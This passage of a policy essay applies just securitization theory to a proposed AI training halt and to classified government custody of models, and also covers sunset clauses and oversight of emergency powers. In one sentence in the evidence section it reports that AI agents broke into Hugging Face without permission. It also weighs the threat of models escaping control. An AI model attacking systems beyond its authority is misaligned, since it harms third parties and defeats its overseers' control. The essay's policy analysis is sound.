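1. Just reason. There must be an objective existential threat, meaning a sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of a social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals. The deaths that have already happened are not enough, so officials need evidence that something much worse could follow. The threshold is lower than human extinction, and a danger to a country's hospitals and power supply might meet it. Both measures need this evidence.

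2. Just referent. The thing officials want to protect must serve basic human needs. Humanity passes easily, because Floyd considers people valuable in themselves. A state must meet a minimum level of its own people's needs and respect the needs of outsiders. A government that took custody of AI models to dominate other countries would have trouble passing.

3. Right intention. Officials must sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting. Leading states and companies might support a halt to preserve their lead. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's extinction warning in 2023 and praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later. Custody invites more suspicion, since the armed forces would gain a powerful system.

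4. Proportionality of the decision. The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and the only good that counts is protection from the threat. A halt would delay useful research and cost companies income, which may be acceptable if it prevents a catastrophe. Officials who justify custody by the danger of losing control cannot count a military lead over China as a benefit.

5. Chance of success. Securitization must be more likely to work than less harmful alternatives. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objected that this would rule out brave resistance by groups likely to lose, but Floyd replied that only the comparison matters. A halt with a 30% chance of working could therefore pass if mandatory testing had a 10% chance. A halt that one country secretly broke might do worse than testing in both. Custody would probably be better than testing at preventing theft, but it would not prevent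 an accident inside the classified facility.

Three more criteria apply while the measures are in force.

6. Proportionality of the measures. Floyd (2019), in *Just Conduct in Securitization*, rejects measures that exceed the threat or target another issue. Inspectors enforcing a halt should leave small models and ordinary uses alone. Officials should not use custody to punish a company for its politics.

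7. Necessity. The measures must be effective, cause as little harm as possible and do less harm to the thing they protect than giving up securitization would. A ban on training more capable models is less harmful than closing every AI service, but it does nothing about dangerous models that people have already copied. Custody fails if restricting access would protect people equally well, or if the secret work makes another escape more likely.

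8. Discrimination. Officials must respect a limited set of human rights. Inspecting chips and electricity use would affect few people's rights, whereas monitoring every programmer would affect many. Custody could violate this criterion if the government prosecuted engineers for warning the public about a danger.

The last three govern the return to ordinary politics.

9. Timing. Officials must end just measures once they have neutralized the threat, and unjust ones immediately. This is difficult for both proposals, because the danger from AI may shrink without ever disappearing.

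10. Action. They should announce the end publicly and stop both the measures and the security language. Governments could easily announce the end of a halt. Outsiders would struggle to check that a classified programme had really closed.

11. Long-term aim. They should repair the damage and make another emergency less likely. After a halt, governments could agree on permanent testing rules. After custody, the American government could return the models or compensate their owners, and publish an account of what its engineers did.

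The halt has the better moral case if inspectors can detect cheating, mainly because it addresses the danger directly and gives no government a new weapon. The rival powers may never agree to it, though. Custody is easier to arrange, but continued development in secret weakens the argument that it protects people from losing control of AI. Custody would be easier to defend as a brief measure against theft, with further training suspended.

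The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials in a panic would have time to work through such a list, or would admit that they were securitizing anything. Floyd answers that liberal democracies usually allow some time for deliberation. In Britain, about two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first asking people with symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown taking legal effect. She also hopes her criteria will help the public hold leaders to account, as just war principles do when governments break them. That seems a more realistic use for them than guiding decisions in the first few hours of an AI crisis.

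In *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd ties a government's duty to securitize to last resort, the point at which officials have tried plausible, less harmful alternatives and these have failed. The American government had not reached that point by December 2026, because it had tried voluntary commitments but not the mandatory testing and independent audits that Senator Cantwell wanted.

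### Facts that would change the answer

People who accept all of Floyd's criteria could still disagree about AI because they disagree about the threat it poses. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but unsupported claims. Some authors relied on speculative calculations, and others assumed that machines would become conscious. The reviewers searched for papers in September 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That breach showed that AI agents can attack another company without permission, but not that they could defeat a state. The review also assessed arguments rather than AI systems, so the weaknesses it found do not prove that the danger is absent.

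*Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory* (Rataj, 2022) argues that Floyd underestimates how complicated it is to evaluate a threat. Floyd judges whether securitization is permissible by the evidence available at the time, so a government could act rightly and later turn out to have been mistaken about the threat. But this standard does not settle how officials should act when experts disagree about the evidence.

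| If evidence showed that | Verified halt | Classified custody |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models would probably escape control | Much stronger case | Weaker case, unless the engineers stopped training |
| The main danger was criminals using existing models | Weaker case, because those models would remain available | Stronger case, if nobody had copied the weights |
| Inspectors could not detect secret training | Weaker case | Somewhat stronger case, because an agreement could not replace it |
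| Mandatory testing would work equally well | No case | No case |

Because an incident could produce some of these findings, officials have reason to investigate before choosing a lasting measure. If they must act first, they can choose something brief and easy to undo, such as suspending the model involved.

### Cato's complaint about unexplained power

The Cato Institute objects that the American government is defining AI companies' duties without defining its own powers. No rule specifies which agency decides whether a company has kept its promises, or what counts as breaking them. Emil Michael, whom Cato identifies as vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato argues that such threats can make a supposedly voluntary agreement compulsory. It also warns that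 a president could punish a company for political speech by calling its model dangerous, because officials do not have to publish their reasons.

Cato exaggerates when it claims that no statute limits the government and that companies cannot turn to the courts. Commerce cited two legal grounds for its June letter, and Anthropic won one of its lawsuits against the Pentagon. The 2018 export-control law does exempt decisions made under it from the usual judicial review, but companies can still bring constitutional claims. A company would struggle to challenge an order that did not explain what danger it was meant to prevent.

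Officials sometimes have a good reason for secrecy, because a full explanation of a jailbreak could teach criminals how to use it. They could still publish the legal standard and the type of danger, and show the details to a judge in a closed hearing. The judge could then compare the stated danger with the evidence, which would also help with Floyd's criterion of right intention. Supporters of stricter AI rules share Cato's interest in clear limits on officials, because a safety rule provides little safety if a president can waive it for friends and use it against critics.

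### Making exceptional measures end

An expiry date forces someone to reconsider a measure. In the Roman Republic, the Senate appointed dictators for at most six months and kept control of the budget. Kemp reports that Rome used the office 95 times over 300 years with little abuse. But the limit depended on political custom, and in the first century BC Sulla and Caesar used their armies to gain power without a time limit.

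It also matters who can extend the measure. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents routinely do. Thirty-two were in force in February 2020, the oldest about four decades old. Congress can vote to end one, but it needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. In March 2019, Trump vetoed Congress's attempt to end his emergency at the Mexican border.

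Legislative renewal is stronger when a measure expires unless lawmakers reapprove it. Congress set such a limit on the section of the PATRIOT Act that the NSA used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That section lapsed on June 1, 2015, and Congress restored it the next day in a law that banned the bulk collection. But renewal can become a formality. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras notes that the UN always renews the time-limited mandates of its counterterrorism offices. In Britain, emergency regulations lapse after seven days without Parliament's approval, but The Justice Gap warns that a cynical government could reissue them each week even after losing the vote.

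People also disagree about whether a renewal vote provides real scrutiny. Counsel's *Emergency State*, a review of a book on Britain's COVID-19 rules, describes how the book portrays Parliament as submissive. Notes on the Style of the Law (2022), a legal website, criticizes an author for dismissing Parliament's six-monthly votes on lockdown rules as a sham. A legislature can have good reasons to approve a measure repeatedly, so the number of renewals alone does not show whether the scrutiny was real.

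Lawmakers need independent access to evidence to make these decisions well. Congress had extended the phone-records section several times before Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection to the public in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified information, then examined the programme and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress therefore had evidence from outside the NSA when it changed the law. But the independence of such a board depends on its members' job security. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

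With published criteria, everyone can know what would end a measure. In August 2020 the FAA published the changes it proposed to require before the 737 MAX could fly again, and invited public comments. It lifted the grounding that November, after approving the new software and pilot training. Published criteria can work less well when a powerful government wants more than they require, as happened with Iraq. In 1991 the UN Security Council promised to lift its ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, which gave Iraq's government less reason to cooperate.

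Governments could end an AI halt when developers passed published tests of whether they could keep their models under control. They could also require a new vote every six months to extend the halt. The drawback of a fixed end date is that a company could prepare a larger training run and start it as soon as the halt ended. If a government held models in classified custody, legislators could vote on renewal and outside experts with clearance could inspect the models, but publishing detailed criteria for ending custody might reveal what the models can do. Officials could instead publish a general condition, such as having a safe way to return each model to its owner, and let the outside experts decide whether it had been met.
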